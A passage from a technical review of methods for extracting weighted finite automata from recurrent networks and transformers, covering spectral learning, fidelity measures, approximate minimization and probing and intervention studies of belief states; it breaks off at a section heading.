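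1. **Choose prefixes and suffixes.** Sample a string, add all its prefixes to one list and all its suffixes to the other, and repeat until the lists are long enough.
2. **Fill the tables by querying the network.** The table H contains the value of uv for every prefix u and suffix v. For each symbol σ, a further table Hσ contains the value of uσv.
3. **Choose a rank r and factorize.** A *singular value decomposition* writes H as a sum of tables of rank 1, each with a *singular value* that measures its size. Keeping the r largest gives the table of rank r closest to H in total squared error. Write this table as P × S, where P has r columns and S has r rows.
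4. **Compute the weights.** Here P⁺ and S⁺ are pseudo-inverses, which are the same as ordinary inverses when P and S are square and invertible:
   - start weights = (row of H for the empty prefix) × S⁺
   - end weights = P⁺ × (column of H for the empty suffix)
   - Mσ = P⁺ × Hσ × S⁺

The last formula follows from the meaning of P and S. The value of uσv is the forward vector after u, times Mσ, times the weights for v, so Hσ = P × Mσ × S. Multiplying Hσ by the pseudo-inverse of P on the left and the pseudo-inverse of S on the right leaves Mσ.

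If H has the same rank as the full Hankel matrix, and the list of prefixes contains every prefix of its members, the automaton is exact when r equals that rank. A poor choice of strings can make the rank too low. For example, if the function counts a's, a table that uses only the empty string and b as prefixes and suffixes contains only zeros. Eyraud and Ayache compared two ways to sample the strings on 48 artificial problems, and tested the automata on strings generated by the network. Automata built from strings of random symbols disagreed with the network about the most likely next symbol 34% of the time, compared with 26% for those built from strings sampled from the network.

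The tables get large quickly. With 1,000 prefixes, 1,000 suffixes and ten symbols, there are 11 tables with a million entries each. *Connecting Weighted Automata, Tensor Networks and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* (Li, Precup and Rabusseau, 2020) gives a version of the method that can be exponentially faster if the tables are already in a compressed form called a tensor train.

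### Counting a's with the spectral method

A simple example is the function that counts the a's in a string, with the empty string and a as both prefixes and suffixes. Its values on the empty string, a and aa are 0, 1 and 2, so H has the rows [0, 1] and [1, 2]. Inserting an a between each prefix and suffix gives Ha, with the rows [1, 2] and [2, 3]. Inserting a b doesn't change the count, so Hb = H. H has rank 2, so the automaton needs two states.

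The simplest factorization is P = H and S = the identity matrix. The inverse of H has the rows [−2, 1] and [1, 0], and the formulas give:

- start weights: the first row of H, [0, 1]
- end weights: H⁻¹ times the column [0, 1], which is [1, 0]
- Ma = H⁻¹ × Ha, with the rows [0, −1] and [1, 2]
- Mb = H⁻¹ × H, the identity matrix

This is the counting machine with a negative weight from the comparison of two such machines above. Other factorizations of the same H give other machines:

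| Factorization | Start weights | Ma, row by row | End weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P = H, S = identity | [0, 1] | [0, −1], [1, 2] | [1, 0] |
| P = [1, 0], [1, 1] and S = [0, 1], [1, 1] | [1, 0] | [1, 1], [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| Singular value decomposition (rounded) | [0.92, 0.38] | [1.71, −0.29], [1.71, 0.29] | [0.38, −0.92] |

The second row is the readable counting machine, and the third is what the algorithm would typically produce. All three compute the same function, but few people would recognize the third as a counter.

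The decomposition measures only how closely P × S matches the table. A change of basis leaves that product unchanged, so all the equivalent machines fit equally well, however readable they are. The algorithm picks one by a mathematical convention, which makes the columns of P perpendicular to one another. Neither the fit nor the convention favours zeros, whole numbers or positive weights, so selecting a readable machine would require an extra criterion, such as a penalty for negative weights or for the number of transitions.

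Drawings of extracted automata can hide this problem. Ayache and colleagues show a five-state automaton that closely approximates its network, but they leave out every transition with a weight between −0.05 and 0.05. This makes the drawing tidier, but a reader can't use it to calculate a string's exact weight, and a small weight may matter if large weights follow it on the same path.

The outputs can also be negative. Across the artificial problems, the automata that best matched the networks' probabilities gave negative values to between 0% and 41% of the test strings. Ayache and colleagues treat these values as zero. On one dataset where negative values were common, they mostly occurred on strings to which the network assigned very low probabilities.

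Choosing r below the true rank makes the machine smaller but changes the function. The singular values of H in the counting example are about 2.41 and 0.41. Keeping only the first gives an automaton with one state, which multiplies its weight by 1.71 for every a:

| Number of a's | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output with two states | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Output with one state | 0.35 | 0.60 | 1.03 | 1.76 | 74.3 |

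The smaller machine is deterministic and very easy to read, but it computes exponential growth instead of a count. Its errors are tolerable on the short strings in the table H but large on longer ones.

### Choosing the shape first

Another way to get readable states is to design them before the extraction. In *Approximating probabilistic models as weighted finite automata*, Suresh, Roark and colleagues (2021) start with a deterministic automaton without weights and fit only the weights to a network or another model. In one of their examples, someone draws an automaton for the phrases people use to set an alarm, and a general language model supplies the probabilities. In another, each state stands for the last one or two symbols.

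In the basic case, the best weights are proportions. For example, if strings generated by the network pass through a state 1,000 times and the next symbol is *a* 600 of those times, the transition on *a* gets weight 0.6. These weights minimize the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

The user knows what every state means, so this method looks the most promising for readability. But if the network tracks something the chosen states can't represent, no choice of weights will reveal it. Suresh and colleagues were mainly interested in speed and compactness, for uses such as phone keyboards, and did not test whether people understood the resulting automata.

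### Extending the methods to transformers

A *transformer*, the kind of network behind most current language models, uses *attention* to draw on all the earlier symbols at each step, instead of passing a hidden state from one symbol to the next. Extraction methods that rely on hidden states therefore need a substitute for them, but methods that use only outputs still work. Weiss and colleagues noted in 2019 that their weighted version of L\* could be applied to transformers unchanged.

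*Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) trains a recurrent network to imitate the transformer, then applies the 2018 method by Weiss and colleagues to that network. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, object that the clusters then describe the recurrent network's hidden states, not the transformer's. They apply the same method directly to the transformer, using its activations just before its final output step. They also extend the method to *Moore machines*, deterministic automata that can use any number of different state labels instead of just "accept" and "reject".

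Their transformers had one layer and learned very simple rules, such as "only 1s". For five of the seven rules, the method recovered the correct machine in all three runs, each time in less than a third of a second. It did poorly on Parity, the rule that a string contains an odd number of 1s. The transformers had not learned this rule for strings longer than those in training, and near the end of long strings the extracted machines matched the transformers' predictions only about half the time. Adriaensen and Maene conclude that the method works when the transformer has learned a rule that a small automaton can express.

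Agarwal and colleagues extend the spectral method instead. They first rewrite a one-layer transformer as a recurrent network that keeps two running totals, one for the numerator and one for the denominator of the fraction that attention computes. (Their published formulas divide by the denominator twice, but removing one division fixes this.) They then fill a Hankel matrix from the recurrent network's outputs and factorize it as above. The extraction doesn't require this rewriting, because they could fill the matrix directly from the transformer's outputs.

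The size of the table is a more serious obstacle. Agarwal and colleagues' method uses every string up to a chosen length as both a prefix and a suffix. With two symbols and a maximum length of 10, that gives 2,047 prefixes and a table of about four million entries, which a computer can handle. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a maximum length of just 2, there are 2.5 billion prefixes, and the table would have about six billion billion entries. Agarwal and colleagues have not tried the method on a real transformer, and they give this exponential growth as the main reason. Sampling the prefixes and suffixes, as Eyraud and Ayache do for recurrent networks, would make the table manageable, but the guarantees that Agarwal and colleagues prove would no longer apply as stated.

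## How small can an extracted automaton be and still match the network?

Ayache and colleagues responded to the concern about readability by suggesting a smaller automaton that matches the network less closely. How much worse the match becomes depends on the network and the measure used.

### Two measures of agreement

Ayache and colleagues took their 48 synthetic problems from PAutomaC, a competition in learning probability distributions over strings. The strings in each problem came from a randomly built machine with 6 to 73 states and 4 to 23 symbols. For each problem, they trained a recurrent network on the strings and extracted automata with 1 to 100 states from it. They did the same for two real datasets, one of English verbs spelled letter by letter and one of fuel-consumption readings from trucks.

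One of their measures was the *perplexity ratio*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a set of strings. A perplexity of 4 means the model is about as uncertain as someone guessing among four equally likely strings. The ratio is the network's perplexity divided by the automaton's, so it is 1 if they predict equally well and 0.5 if the automaton's perplexity is twice as high. On the competition's test strings the ratio can exceed 1, which is also a mismatch if the aim is to imitate the network, because the automaton may be closer than the network to the machine that generated the data.

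The other main measure, *normalized discounted cumulative gain* (NDCG), scores how well the automaton ranks the possible next symbols after each prefix. It adds up the network's probabilities for the automaton's five most likely next symbols, counting lower-ranked symbols less. It then divides this total by the same total for the network's own top five, so the score is at most 1. The automaton's probabilities affect the score only through how they rank the symbols.

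### Results on the synthetic problems

The table shows some contrasting cases, measured on the competition's test strings. The number of states and the share of negative outputs are for the automaton with the best perplexity ratio on each problem. The last column gives the best NDCG of any automaton extracted for that problem, and that automaton usually has a different number of states.

| Problem | States | Perplexity ratio | Negative outputs | Best NDCG |
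| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 | 2 | 1.00021 | 0.4% | 0.999 |
| 37 | 11 | 1.00000 | 0.0% | 0.999 |
| 3 | 71 | 1.00012 | 5.0% | 0.993 |
| 21 | 12 | 1.04705 | 37.1% | 0.542 |
| 34 | 96 | 0.99867 | 41.0% | 0.574 |
| 9 | 16 | 0.36845 | 24.6% | 0.792 |

Ayache and colleagues list results for 47 of the 48 problems. The ratio was at least 0.99 on 39 of them. The best automaton had ten states or fewer on seven problems, but the median was 56. The size of the machine that generated the data poorly predicts the size of the best automaton. For example, problem 37 came from a machine with 69 states, and 11 were enough to match the network's perplexity, while the best automaton for problem 3 had 71 states even though the original machine had 25.

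These sizes are rough, because Ayache and colleagues chose each best automaton using the same strings they scored it on. For problem 45, the best number of states is 2 by perplexity ratio and 62 by NDCG. On strings the network generated, it is 19 by perplexity ratio and 4 by NDCG. All four automata score above 0.998, so the differences in size mostly reflect tiny differences in score. Selecting the automata this way also makes their scores a little too high.

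The two measures sometimes disagree badly. On six problems, including 21 and 34, the perplexity ratio was at least 0.99 but no automaton reached an NDCG of 0.8. This is probably because perplexity counts each string in proportion to its probability, so a few common strings can determine the result. NDCG gives every prefix in the test set the same weight, including prefixes of very unlikely strings.

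The effect of negative outputs on perplexity fits this explanation. Perplexity uses logarithms, which are undefined for negative numbers, so Ayache and colleagues replaced every negative output with 10^−30. Doing this to a string with 1% of the total probability would nearly double the automaton's perplexity. On problem 34, 41% of the strings had negative outputs but the perplexity hardly changed, so those strings must have almost no probability between them. This supports using the automaton to approximate the whole distribution, but a reader who traced the test strings by hand would get a negative probability for about two in five.

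### Arrows missing from a drawing

Ayache and colleagues drew the five-state automaton from problem 24 without the transitions whose weights lie between −0.05 and 0.05. The complete automaton matches the network very closely, with a perplexity ratio of 0.99849 and an NDCG of 0.99848, but these scores don't apply to the drawing. With five states and at least four symbols, the automaton has at least 100 possible transitions, and spectral extraction usually gives nearly all of them a nonzero weight.

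Small weights can add up. A probabilistic automaton with 23 symbols, the largest alphabet in the competition, could have a state that gives the same chance to each symbol and to stopping. Each chance would be 1/24, or about 0.042, so a drawing with this threshold would show no arrows leaving the state.

The scale of the states also affects which weights fall below 0.05. In Eyraud and Ayache's two-state example, suppose we divide the weights of the two transitions from q0 to q1 by 10, then multiply q1's end weight and the weight of its transition back to q0 by 10. Every string keeps its weight, but the transitions from q0 to q1 now have weights 1/60 and 1/30, so the drawing would omit both. A reader would see no route from the start state to the only state where a string can end, and would conclude that every string has weight 0.

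Spectral extraction sets the scale of the weights by a convention that has no particular connection to how much a transition matters. It would be safer to delete the small transitions from the automaton itself, not just from the drawing, then measure its match with the network again and report that score with the drawing.

### Larger networks and harder data

In their 2020 follow-up, Eyraud and Ayache trained larger networks, filled larger tables and added 14 datasets from the SPiCe competition, for 62 in total. They also used a stricter measure, *WER-D* (word error rate for distillation), the share of prefixes after which the automaton and the network differ on the most likely next symbol. As mentioned earlier, filling the table with the network's own strings lowered average WER-D from 34% to 26%.

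Problem 9 went from one of the worst results to one of the best. An automaton with 500 states disagreed with the network after 2.4% of prefixes, and one with 16 states after about 6%. In 2018, the best automaton also had 16 states, but its perplexity was 2.7 times the network's. The network was also new, so the comparison does not isolate the cause, but the earlier failure was probably due more to the choice of table than to the number of states.

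Better tables did not help everywhere. On problem 34, the best automaton still disagreed with the network 77% of the time. Eyraud and Ayache write that most WER-D scores were below 0.2, but in their detailed results only 21 of the 62 datasets score below 0.2, and all 21 are synthetic. On the 14 SPiCe datasets, the average disagreement was 67%, and only one was below 50%. For the English verbs, even the best automaton, with 250 states, disagreed with its network 59% of the time.

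### What the singular values say about size

Eyraud and Ayache looked at the singular values of each network's Hankel table, which fell steeply and then levelled off close to zero. They called the number of values before the levelling off the *Hankel rank*. On the synthetic problems it ranged from 4 to 34 and averaged 15. The best automata were much larger, with about 175 states on average.

Eyraud and Ayache argue that the extra states bring no significant improvement, and that the networks therefore behave almost like finite-state machines. Their own results are less favourable. On average over the 48 synthetic problems, cutting the automaton to its Hankel rank raises WER-D by about 0.14, which takes the disagreement from roughly 26% to 40%. The average also hides very different cases:

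| Problem | States at Hankel rank | Disagreement | States in best automaton | Disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 | 4 | 0.1% | 75 | 0% |
| 4 | 13 | 18% | 100 | 18% |
| 41 | 7 | 48% | 250 | 5% |
| 47 | 9 | 82% | 100 | 23% |

On problem 41, NDCG falls by only 0.045 at the smaller size. So when the seven-state automaton predicts a different symbol from the network, the network probably gives that symbol nearly as high a probability as the one it ranks first. This loss of accuracy may not matter to someone who wants a general picture. On problem 47, NDCG falls by 0.52, so the nine-state automaton ranks the next symbols quite differently from the network.

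The speed at which the singular values approach zero is informative, but the fact that they approach zero is not strong evidence of a finite-state machine. Their squares add up to the sum of the squared entries in the table. A string of length n appears in n + 1 entries, one for each way of splitting it into a prefix and a suffix. If the strings have a finite average length, this sum is finite, so the singular values have to approach zero whatever the network computes.

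The largest singular values also depend mostly on common strings. If a long string has a probability of 10^−10, an error of 10^−6 in its entry barely affects the table but is 10,000 times the string's probability. An error that large can make the output negative or change which symbol looks most likely to come next. This is probably why an automaton can fit the table closely and still make many wrong predictions.

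Adding states does not reliably make an inaccurate automaton match the network better. Eyraud and Ayache found that the match usually improves quickly at first, then gets worse beyond a fairly small number of states and often settles far from its best level. This is probably partly because the extraction formulas divide by the singular values, so very small ones magnify any errors in the table.

### When choosing fewer states works

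Choosing a smaller rank works well for a network like the one for problem 45, where a four-state automaton reproduces almost every prediction. To check whether it works for another network, a user can extract automata of several sizes and compare each with the network on more than one measure.

A smaller automaton is most likely to lose behaviour that depends on rare events. Suppose one string in 1,000 begins with x, and those strings always end in y. The states that record the initial x contribute very little to the table, so a small automaton will probably leave them out. The average scores would hardly change, but this rule might be the most important thing to find for someone checking the network for unusual behaviour.

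A smaller automaton may also still be too big to read. With ten symbols, an automaton can have this many weights, including the start and end weights:

| States | Weights |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 260 |
| 15 | 2,280 |
| 175 | 306,600 |

Reducing an automaton from 175 states to 15 removes more than 99% of its weights. But in the path-finding experiment by Yoghourdjian and colleagues, people already failed at most tasks in networks with 200 to 300 links.

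An *n-gram* model may be easier to understand than a spectral automaton of the same accuracy. It predicts the next symbol from the last n − 1 symbols. It is a deterministic automaton in which each state stands for a recent history, so the meaning of each state is known. Eyraud and Ayache built n-gram models from about ten million symbols generated by each network. On the networks' own strings, the n-gram model had a lower WER-D than the best spectral automaton on 25 of the 48 synthetic problems. Most of these models used only the last two or three symbols. For an alphabet of ten symbols, that means 100 or 1,000 main states, which is a lot to draw, but a reader can easily look up any one of them.

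### Approximate minimization

*Approximate minimization* means looking for the best automaton of a given size, rather than extracting automata of several sizes and comparing them. *A Canonical Form for Weighted Automata and Applications to Approximate Minimization* (2015) converts an automaton into a singular value automaton and removes the states with the smallest singular values. The error bound depends only on the function the automaton computes, not on which automaton one starts with. Deleting states directly from an arbitrary automaton has no such guarantee, because the weights on a state depend on the choice of basis.

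This method bounds the error but does not necessarily give the best automaton of that size. Lacroce, Panangaden and Rabusseau (2022) explain in *Towards an AAK Theory Approach to Approximate Minimization in the Multi-Letter Case* that simply reducing the rank of the Hankel table does not give it either. For example, the table for the function that counts a's, with the empty string, a and aa as prefixes and suffixes, has the rows [0, 1, 2], [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4]. The closest table of rank 1 has 1.65 in the entry for the empty prefix followed by aa, but 2.03 in the entry for a followed by a. Both entries must equal the function's value on aa, so no function has this table.

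A theorem that Adamyan, Arov and Krein published in 1971 (AAK) solves the problem for alphabets with one symbol. It applies when error is measured by the *spectral norm*, the largest singular value of the difference between two tables. The best consistent table of rank k has an error equal to the (k + 1)th largest singular value of the original table, so requiring consistency does not increase the error. The smallest number of states that keeps the error within a chosen tolerance is therefore the number of singular values above that tolerance. If the singular values are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.004, two states are enough for a tolerance of 0.01.

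*Extracting Weighted Automata for Approximate Minimization in Language Modelling* (Lacroce, Panangaden and Rabusseau, 2021) extended this to networks whose Hankel matrix may have infinite rank. The algorithm queries the network on strings up to some length and needs no access to its internals. The error is at most the best possible error plus twice the total probability of all longer strings. If that probability is 0.1%, the extra error is at most 0.002.

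The spectral norm also limits the error on every string, so if the error in this norm is 0.01, no string's value is off by more than 0.01. This is useful for common strings, but an automaton can still give a string of probability 0.0001 a value of zero or less. *Optimal Spectral-Norm Approximate Minimization of Weighted Finite Automata* (2021) warns that the best automaton by this norm may not be the best by others. Lacroce and colleagues did not test their method on next-symbol predictions, which would mean little with a one-symbol alphabet.

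The restriction to one symbol is severe, because strings of a's differ only in length. For larger alphabets, a best approximation is proven to exist, but the 2022 paper by Lacroce and colleagues left open how to construct it. Even a full solution would not determine the basis, so the weights could still be unreadable.

### Recent measurements on language models

Small automata can match networks that have learned simple rules. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) reports a fidelity of 100 on all seven Tomita languages, simple languages that researchers have used as test cases since the 1980s. The paper leaves networks trained on real tasks to future work.

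Natural language is much harder to match. In *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained hidden Markov models to imitate GPT2-large, a language model from 2019. Words such as "season" and "game" should be more likely after "they fired the coach after just one" than after the same text with "employee" in place of "coach", but the hidden Markov model's predictions were almost the same for both. When the researchers used the language model to set the probabilities of the hidden states and trained the two parts together, perplexity on continuations fell by about 10% to 15% at every size they tried. For the next token alone, it fell by 60%. So part of the problem is how a hidden Markov model summarizes the text so far, and adding states may be an inefficient way to fix that.

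*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) found a simpler structure in modern language models, but in a different table. As in a Hankel matrix, the rows are beginnings of texts and the columns are possible continuations, but the entries are *logits*, which are essentially logarithms of next-token probabilities. Tables of low rank approximate this table well. For OLMo-7b, the singular values are roughly proportional to the rank raised to the power −0.536, so halving them takes nearly four times the rank. This gradual decline does not indicate any particular number of states.

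Low rank in logits does not imply a small weighted automaton either, because undoing a logarithm can raise the rank. For example, the table with rows [0, 0, 0], [0, 1, 2] and [0, 2, 4] has rank 1. If its entries are base-2 logarithms, the original numbers are [1, 1, 1], [1, 2, 4] and [1, 4, 16], which have rank 3. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) finds much more structure in the logits of modern models than in their probabilities. Golowich and colleagues show that exact low rank in logits corresponds to a network that updates a short list of numbers by a separate linear rule for each token, much as a weighted automaton updates its forward vector, and then applies a non-linear step to get probabilities. A weighted automaton lacks that last step, so it may need many more states. It is not known how many a practical transformer would require, and Agarwal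 and colleagues (2026) list a version of this question as an open problem.

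## Does an automaton that matches a network show how the network works?

Take the rule that a string contains an odd number of *a*'s. A deterministic automaton needs two states for it, "even so far" and "odd so far", and switches between them on every *a*. Someone who extracts this automaton from a network could be making any of three claims:

- The automaton predicts the network's outputs.
- An observer can decode the automaton's current state from the network's activations, the numbers it computes along the way.
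- The network uses those states, so changing "even" to "odd" inside it changes its answer.

The first claim does not imply the second. A network could store the whole string and count the *a*'s only at the end. The automaton would predict every answer, although nothing inside the network would switch between even and odd while it reads the string. The second claim does not imply the third either. Suppose a network has two units that both flip on every *a*, but only one of them affects the output. An observer could read the state perfectly from the other unit, but changing that unit would not change the output.

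Each claim therefore needs its own test. To test the claim about outputs, researchers compute a fidelity score on a stated set of strings. To test whether the automaton's state can be decoded, they fit a *probe*, a simple model that estimates the state from the activations, and check it on new strings. To test whether the network uses that state, they carry out an *intervention*, in which they replace some activations with those that belong to a different state and check whether the output changes as the automaton predicts.

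### Every network on a computer has an equivalent automaton

A recurrent network with 400 hidden units, each stored as a 32-bit number, carries 12,800 bits from one symbol to the next. It has up to 2^12,800 configurations, a number with 3,854 digits. Turning each configuration into a state, with an arrow for each symbol to the configuration that follows, gives a deterministic automaton that matches the network on every string. This automaton explains nothing, because its transitions just list what the network does in each case, so we learn nothing new from the mere existence of a matching automaton. We learn more from a small one, because it shows that most differences between configurations don't affect the outputs.

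Transformers don't pass on a fixed number of bits in this way, so they need a different construction. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) gives one for transformers in which an encoder reads the input and a decoder writes the output. These transformers use fixed-precision numbers and get no information about each symbol's position in the string. The construction produces a *distributed automaton*, which has a copy at every position of the text, and all the copies update together.

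The state of each copy is a string of bits. Most of the bits store the activations at that position, and a few record which step of the computation comes next. With 512 numbers of 32 bits at each position, the activations take 16,384 bits. In the steps where the transformer processes each position separately, the automaton's transition function is a look-up table with an entry for every possible input.

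Attention adds up numbers from many positions. At fixed precision, repeatedly adding the same number eventually stops changing the total. Each copy therefore needs only enough memory to count how many other positions are in each state, up to some limit.

Such constructions can show what a whole class of networks can compute. For instance, the transformers that Ahvonen and colleagues study can recognize inputs with exactly five *a*'s, but not inputs with more *a*'s than *b*'s. Lin and Barcelo (2025) survey similar results in *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers*, including that transformers whose attention picks out a single position at a time can't compute the odd-or-even rule for strings of every length. Lin and Barcelo also distinguish what a transformer can express from what training can find. Neither shows how a particular trained network does its task.

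### Proving that a network and an automaton agree

*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) proves that no algorithm can always decide whether a weighted automaton matches a recurrent language model exactly, meaning that both give every string the same weight. This holds even if the automaton is deterministic and probabilistic. The networks in the proof have one hidden layer, rational weights and the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0.

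The proof uses an automaton with one state and one symbol. At each step, it produces another *a* with probability 1/2 and stops with probability 1/2. The network simulates an arbitrary computer program as it reads *a*'s. While the program runs, the network assigns the same probabilities as the automaton. If the program halts, a hidden unit switches on and makes *a* more likely. The two models therefore agree on all strings exactly when the program never halts, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for every program.

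The result doesn't rule out a proof of equivalence for a particular network and automaton, and Marzouk and de la Higuera leave open whether it extends to other common activation functions, such as the sigmoid. The simulation stores the program's memory in the digits of the hidden units' values, so it needs unlimited precision. On a real computer the network has finitely many configurations, so an algorithm could in principle decide the question, but 2^12,800 configurations are too many to check one by one.

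If a network's probabilities over all strings add up to 1, we can check whether any string's probability differs by more than 0.01 between the network and a probabilistic automaton. We list strings and compare their probabilities until the listed strings cover at least 99% of the total probability in each model. Each remaining string has a probability of at most 0.01 in both models, so its two probabilities can't differ by more than 0.01. This always finishes, but it can take very long. Even for strings up to a fixed length, the problem is NP-hard, including for networks that store their numbers in only a few bits.

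In practice, people compare the two models on samples of strings, which is enough for many purposes. If the measured errors are acceptable, an automaton can replace a slower network on a phone. Developers can also use the automaton to find tests for the network. When the automaton accepts a string that it should reject, a developer can run the network on the same string. If the network accepts it too, the network has a fault, however it reached its answer.

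The mechanism matters more when someone wants to predict behaviour they have not tested. Agreement between the automaton and the network on strings of ten symbols is weak evidence about strings of 1,000 if the network might be storing and counting instead of updating a state. Such agreement is also weak evidence about what the network will do after more training or after someone removes part of it.

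### Looking for four states in a small transformer

Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, tests all three claims on networks trained on data from a hidden Markov model with four states, six symbols and a known table of transitions to recover. The model has three versions with the same transitions but different *observability*, which is how much a symbol reveals about the state that emitted it. The first state emits its most common symbol 78% of the time in the easy version, 45% in the medium version and 24% in the hard one.

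At each level, X trained five two-layer transformers from different random starting points. All 15 came within about 0.02 nats per symbol of the best possible predictor, so they gave the correct symbol at most about 2% less probability on average. The first claim therefore holds for every network, in the sense that the hidden Markov model's optimal predictions closely match the network's.

To look for states, X sorted the activations into four clusters and used the known states in one set of sequences to match each cluster to a state. It then built a recovered transition table from how often one cluster followed another in new sequences. The transition error in the table below is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the rows of the true and recovered tables, where 0 means a perfect match. The last column comes from an intervention described below.

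| Observability | Error, trained | Error, untrained | Error, shuffled clusters | Swap gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 | 0.227 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 | 0.072 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.002 |

In the easy version, a transformer with random weights did almost as well as the trained network, so the recovered transitions are not evidence that the network learned the four states. The untrained network's activations still carry information about recent symbols, which reveal a lot about the state in this version. A comparison with only the shuffled clusters would have made the result look like strong evidence of learning. In the medium version, training reduced the error by about 0.05 for all five starting points. In the hard version, the trained network did no better than the shuffled or untrained controls.

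Similar caution applies to probes for belief states (the probabilities that an observer should assign to the hidden states). In the easy version, a linear probe on the trained network explained 92.5% of the variation in the correct beliefs. But its error was barely lower than that of a probe on the untrained network, and a probe given only the last four symbols did slightly better than both. A high decoding score can therefore reflect information that is easy to get from the input, whatever the network has learned.

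X intervened by replacing the activations at one position with activations from another sequence. The swap gap is how much more the output changed when the replacement activations came from a different cluster than when they came from the same cluster. In the easy version, the output changed by an average of 0.236 with a different cluster and 0.009 with the same cluster.

The gap shrinks more than a hundredfold between the easy and hard versions, partly because the hard version leaves less to change. All of its states emit similar symbols, so the network's predictions hardly vary. A different-cluster swap has 27 times the effect of a same-cluster swap in the easy version and 3 times in the hard version. A second intervention gives clearer evidence of failure. It replaced the activations with the average for a chosen cluster and measured how far the output was from the true symbol probabilities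 for that state. In the easy version, the error was 0.323 with the right cluster and 0.938 with a wrong one. In the hard version, the errors were 0.0223 and 0.0228, so the choice of cluster made almost no difference.

The interventions may also be a weaker test of whether the network uses the automaton's states than they seem. They change activations that the paper labels resid_post_1. If layers are numbered from zero, as is usual, this is the output of the second and last layer, and only the final step that produces probabilities comes after it. Swapping activations there gives the recipient the donor's prediction. The gap would then show that contexts in the same cluster lead to similar predictions, but not that the network carries the state forward and updates it on the next symbol, as an automaton does.

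The study is also limited in scope. All the networks had two layers and were trained on synthetic data, and the number of states in the clustering method was set to four in advance. A second transition table gave the same pattern across the three levels, which supports the result, but X added this table and the untrained transition control after the main experiment. He says the evidence does not support any claim about state machines in frontier models of natural language.

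### Belief states as positions in a continuous space

An observer of a hidden Markov model can have infinitely many belief states, so four clusters may be the wrong thing to look for. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for the belief states in a transformer they trained on strings from a model with three hidden states and three symbols. Each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one hidden state, and together the possible belief states form a fractal.

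They then fitted a linear map from the transformer's *residual stream*, the list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to, to the correct beliefs. A two-dimensional slice of the 64-dimensional activations closely reproduced the fractal. This match emerged gradually during training, and it held when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which string, the map sent every point to the centre of the triangle. Both tests indicate that the map was not simply overfitting.

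The network also retained information that was not needed to predict the next symbol. A second process generates two random bits, then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between belief states explained 95% of the variation in distances between their representations in the network, while distances between next-symbol predictions explained 31%. For this process, the researchers could decode the belief states only by combining activations from all layers.

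Because belief states are rescaled forward vectors, these networks seem closer to a non-deterministic weighted automaton than to a deterministic one. But a linear probe can't show which weighted automaton a network resembles. Changing an automaton's basis applies a linear map to its forward vectors, so if one linear probe can recover them, another can recover those of any equivalent automaton of the same size, including one with unreadable weights.

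The 2024 paper also states that it did not test whether the network uses the beliefs to do Bayesian updating. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examines how a one-layer transformer computes these beliefs. An automaton updates its forward vector one symbol at a time, so the effect of each symbol depends on the belief before it. The transformer's attention instead starts from the average belief and adds a separate correction for each symbol, with less weight on earlier symbols. If the process moves to each of the other two states with probability 0.15, the weight is multiplied by 0.55 for each step back. A later part of the layer then converts this rough estimate into the correct belief.

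Piotrowski and colleagues derived this pattern from theory and found it in the trained weights. They also tested the prediction that the corrections alternate in sign when the process moves to each other state with a probability above 1/3, which makes the factor negative. One attention head can't produce this alternation because its attention weights are never negative. Transformers with one head represented the beliefs incompletely and predicted worse, while those with two heads used one for the positive corrections and the other for the negative. This is better evidence about the mechanism than a successful probe, although it covers only tiny networks and one family of processes. It also shows that a transformer can arrive at an automaton's belief states without following the automaton's steps.

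A network can also split its state into separate parts that are not visible in a single automaton. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five processes in parallel, each equivalent to a three-state weighted automaton, and encoded each combination of their outputs as one of 432 symbols. A single automaton for the combined process has 3^5 = 243 states, and its normalized forward vector varies in 242 dimensions, while separate vectors for the five processes need only ten dimensions in total.

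In the trained transformer, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, compared with about 100 before training. The parts of the activations for different processes were nearly perpendicular to one another, and a network with room for 480 dimensions gave similar results. A 243-state automaton could therefore predict this network perfectly and still represent its organization poorly. Five three-state diagrams would be closer to the mechanism and much easier to read.

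These experiments all used artificial symbols. But in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write ordinary text while a hidden variable with eight states influenced its choice of words. The states formed a ring, and the variable usually stayed in its current state and otherwise moved to a neighbouring one. In a 110-million-parameter transformer trained on this text, a linear probe explained 49% of the variation in the correct beliefs about the variable's state.

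A control network was trained with a variable that could jump from any state to any other, so there was no ring to learn. The same kind of probe on that network explained 41%. Most of the decoding score therefore came from clues in the words, and at most a small part came from knowing how the states follow one another. The ideal observer's beliefs identified the current state 76% of the time, and the probe identified it 58% of the time. Like the 2024 study, this one used probes and did not intervene on the beliefs.

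### An automaton that shows how an algorithm forms

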